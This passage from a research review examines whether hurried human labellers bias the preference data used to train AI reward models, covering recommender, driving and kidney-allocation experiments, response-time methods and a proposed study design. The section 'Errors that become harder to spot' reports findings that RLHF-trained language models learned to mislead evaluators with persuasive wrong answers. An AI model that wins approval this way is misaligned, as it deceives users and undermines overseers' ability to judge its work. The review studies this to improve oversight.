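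Both groups chose films more often when the recommender belonged to their own group. The advantage was 3.1 percentage points with a 5-minute limit and 1.4 points with a 15-minute limit. Agan and colleagues conclude that the recommender's name mattered only to people in a hurry, but the 1.4-point advantage was close to statistical significance (p < 0.10). If the two estimates are about equally precise, the 1.7-point difference between them could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant advantage under either time limit.

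The researchers then trained one algorithm on choices from 70% of the rushed participants and another on choices from 70% of the unrushed ones. Both algorithms ranked films for the remaining participants. The table shows how much people and algorithms favoured recommendations from the user's own group.

| Experiment | Choices, 15 minutes | Choices, 5 minutes | Ranking after training on 15-minute choices | Ranking after training on 5-minute choices |
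|---|---|---|---|---|
| 981 Americans | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | About 1 place higher | 2.7 places higher |
| 753 white men | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places higher | 3.3 places higher |

All four ranking differences were statistically significant, even in the second experiment. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over similar people and films, which removes much of the variation that hides a small bias in individual choices. Ranking can also magnify a bias because a slight difference in predicted popularity may move a film several places.

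This averaging doesn't remove chance patterns in the training data. If the rushed participants happened to pick a few more films with own-group names, the algorithm would reproduce that pattern for every new user. Testing it on many users measures that one algorithm's bias precisely, but another sample of participants might have produced an algorithm with a different bias. The second experiment is weak support for the first because the researchers would need to retrain both algorithms on many random subsets of participants to learn whether hurrying caused the difference.

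The registration for a larger experiment, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), describes a direct test of the difference. The plan was to rush half of a sample of 1,600 white men, with the effect of rushing on own-group preference as the main outcome. A sample of that size could reliably detect an effect of 2.1 points but could miss one of 1.7. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, contains no results.

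Agan and colleagues also examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from users' quick reactions as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users said they thought more about whom to add. Among 662 American users, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for how much users wanted to see each post. The researchers found no such bias in friend suggestions. They found the same pattern across both algorithms among Hindu and Muslim users in India. But they didn't assign users to react quickly or slowly, and the two algorithms differ in other ways that could explain the result.

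### Driving decisions in one second or four

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues put 105 people in the driver's seat of a simulated car. The drivers had to choose which of two obstacles to hit, one in each lane. The obstacles included people, animals and objects. Every driver had 4 seconds to decide in some trials and 1 second in others.

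When one lane was empty, people hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of trials when they had 4 seconds to decide and 12.0% when they had 1 second. The researchers also trained models that gave each obstacle a single value and predicted that drivers would spare the more valuable one. These models correctly predicted 91.6% of the 4-second choices and 80.8% of the 1-second choices.

The range of estimated values was about half as wide with the shorter limit, as one would expect if hurrying mainly added noise. With 4 seconds, for example, the values implied a 65% chance of sparing a boy rather than a man. Halving the difference between their values would reduce this to 58%, which still favours the boy. Sütfeld and colleagues found that separate values for the two limits fitted the choices better than shared ones (p = 0.037). But separate values would also fit better if hurrying had shrunk every value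 by the same proportion, so this result doesn't establish a bias. To do that, they would need to test whether any values changed relative to the others.

Some of the errors may have come from pressing the wrong key, which matters less when a labeller has several minutes to answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to check whether working conditions change the same labeller's judgments, whereas earlier research on labeller bias mostly concerned stable differences between people. These checks are an audit for a possible problem, so they don't replace an experiment that assigns how long labellers have to answer.

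### Response times as a measure of preference

Feedback labels usually don't record how strongly people prefer a reply. Several recent methods estimate this from response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is clearer. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applied this idea to systems that choose which comparison to show a person next. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) reports that these systems learned from substantially less data when they used response times as well as choices. It also extended the approach to neural networks and to comparisons that the system does not select.

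Their method uses the drift-diffusion model. If choosing reply A counts as +1 and choosing reply B as −1, the model implies that

reward difference = average choice / average decision time,

with the boundaries set at a standard distance. If people choose A 73% of the time, the average choice is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. If they take 0.92 units of time on average, the reward difference is 0.5. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds a more general method on the same ratio.

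The table shows the model's predictions for stronger and weaker preferences. The last column gives the number of labels without response times needed to match the precision of one label with a response time. It is calculated from Sawarni and colleagues' formulas for a single pair with many labels.

| Reward difference | Choose the better reply | Average decision time | Labels without times to match one with them |
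|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better reply) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 0.25 | About 190 |

Response times are most useful when nearly everyone chooses the same reply. The choices alone reveal little about how strong the preference is, but people keep deciding faster as it gets stronger. For closely matched replies, where a small bias from haste could change which one the majority chooses, response times add almost no information.

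Sawarni and colleagues' method outperformed training on choices alone in tests with synthetic and partly synthetic data, including one on image preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times. It sorts each labeller's comparisons from quickest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger differences to the quicker ones. Because it doesn't compare times between people, it avoids treating a slow reader as someone with weak preferences. In tests with simulated response times, it needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary training. For language models, the researchers measured preference strength by agreement among labellers instead of response times.

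Reading time makes real labelling times harder to interpret. Forty extra words take about 10 seconds to read, which could hide the difference between a clear preference and a close one. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest grouping texts of similar complexity. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read texts as well as what they chose, and found that reading behaviour helps explain reliability and disagreement. Such records might help separate reading time from decision time.

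Hurrying makes the formula overstate reward differences. In the earlier example, where the labeller's preference was 0.5, hurrying cut her average time from 0.92 to 0.24 units and her share of better choices from 73% to 62%. Her average choice is then also 0.24, so the formula gives a reward difference of 1, twice the true figure. If everyone hurries equally, all differences double and the ranking stays the same. If only some labellers hurry, the method will exaggerate the differences between the replies they judged, even though their choices are less reliable.

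Response times may also help when labellers disagree. Suppose 70% of them slightly prefer reply A, by 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer reply B, by 2. About 52% of the labels will favour A, so a reward model trained on choices alone will rank A higher. But the average preference is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25, which favours B. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate this average. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that choices alone aren't always enough for a model to adapt to people with unfamiliar preferences, and that adding response times solves this problem. Both papers rely on the drift-diffusion model. Whether a few strong preferences should outweigh many weak ones is a value judgment that can't be settled by measuring response times.

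These methods treat a slow choice as a sign that someone found the replies almost equally good, but the case for giving labellers more time assumes that a slow choice may be better considered. Either can be true, because weak preferences and extra caution both slow decisions in the drift-diffusion model. The vet who remembered after a minute that the dog's illness was treatable ended up with a clear preference, but her response time would make it look weak. The basic model also assumes that the evidence favours the same reply on average throughout, whereas hers began to favour the other reply when she remembered the fact. A developer who gives less weight to slow labels could therefore discount the corrections that extra time was meant to produce.

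### How often people reverse a choice

In each of the ten sessions of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, people compared 60 pairs of patients and chose who should receive the only available kidney. The researchers shuffled the order of the information and the position of the patients to make the six repeated pairs harder to recognize. Their larger study recruited 82 people and analysed 52 who had given at least 300 answers.

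On three pairs where almost everyone agreed, people chose their usual patient over 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Based on the study's averages and spread, two of the same person's answers to a controversial pair differed roughly one time in five. This rate is higher because either answer could be the unusual one.

On the controversial pairs, people took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they kept to it. Excluding answers given in under 9 seconds didn't improve consistency, which was 92.1% for the remaining answers and 93.1% for all of them. People were less consistent when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally. These results fit the view that slow answers often reflect close decisions. But people set their own pace, so the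 results don't show whether a deadline would make the same person less consistent or a delay would make them more consistent.

This inconsistency also affects algorithms trained on people's choices. The researchers trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models trained on different sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% to 83% of pairs. Some of the disagreement came from having only 60 choices per session, since even models trained on a perfectly consistent set of rules agreed on only about 89%. The rest suggests that an algorithm's predictions may depend noticeably on the day someone answered.

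*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes questioning people repeatedly so that algorithms learn lasting views instead of passing ones. Repeated questioning should reduce day-to-day noise, but it will not remove a bias caused by hurrying if people hurry in every session.

A baseline for how much repeated labels change in one task may be a poor guide to another. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. The repeated preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were much less stable. The measures aren't directly comparable, because a change of one point counts as stable in the first study, while any switch counts as a change in the second.

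### Errors that become harder to spot

Labellers may need more time as an AI system gets better at winning their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect reward led language models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong. For comparison, the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, their explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure about the answers.

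This comparison changed the reward but not the time evaluators had, so it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught with more time. It suggests that a test of labelling time should include replies from models both before and after training on human approval. If people in a hurry mainly miss persuasive errors, using only replies from models before this training could underestimate the effect of time.

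### What a direct test would require

A direct test would randomly assign labellers to three groups and show each group the same pairs of replies. One group would answer under a deadline, one after an enforced delay, and one with no time constraint. The limits should depend on the length of the replies. For example, if people take about 7 minutes with no constraint, the deadline might be 4 minutes and the delay 12. The analysis should be intent-to-treat, so late answers would still count.

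The researchers would also need to decide in advance which features to study, such as length, agreement with the user or factual accuracy. They could then measure, for example, how often each group chooses the longer reply. The pairs should include some where most people prefer the longer reply and some where most prefer the shorter one, so the researchers can distinguish noise from a bias towards length. To study accuracy, they should include some pairs with errors that experts have confirmed.

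Asking labellers to mark the passages they liked and disliked would help show what they noticed. CH-Wang and colleagues found that this took only 9% longer than a simple choice between two replies. But marking passages could make people think harder, as written justifications improved reasoning in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment. The researchers should therefore ask for marks only after the choice, or only from a separate sample.

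For choices between two replies, the sample-size formula from the cooperation experiments gives the number of independent labels needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²,

where *p* is the share choosing the reply with the feature and *δ* is the difference to detect. With *p* near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift requires about 1,570 labels per group, and a 1-point shift requires about 39,200. At 7 minutes a label, those totals would take about 180 hours and 4,600 hours of work in the free-response group.

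Labels from the same person are not fully independent because, for example, some people consistently favour longer replies. If each person gives *m* labels and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the total number of labels must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 labels each and a correlation of 0.05, the test for a 5-point shift needs about 3,060 labels per group, or 153 people instead of 78. Using only a few pairs of replies would create a similar problem, since the result might depend on those particular replies.

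Some labellers should judge the same pairs again after a fixed interval. One group, the retest baseline, would answer at their own pace both times. Another would answer at their own pace the first time and after an enforced delay the second. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) points out that standard training assumes each person has a preference for the label to capture. Frequent reversals in the baseline group would cast doubt on that assumption. Detecting a rise in reversals from 20% in the baseline group to 24% in the delay group would take about 1,680 independent repeat labels in each.

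Finally, the researchers should train reward models on equal numbers of labels from each group and compare how the models rank new replies. The film experiment shows that one model per group is not enough, so they should repeat the training on many random samples of labellers and check whether the deadline and delay models differ more from each other than models trained on the same group's labels do.
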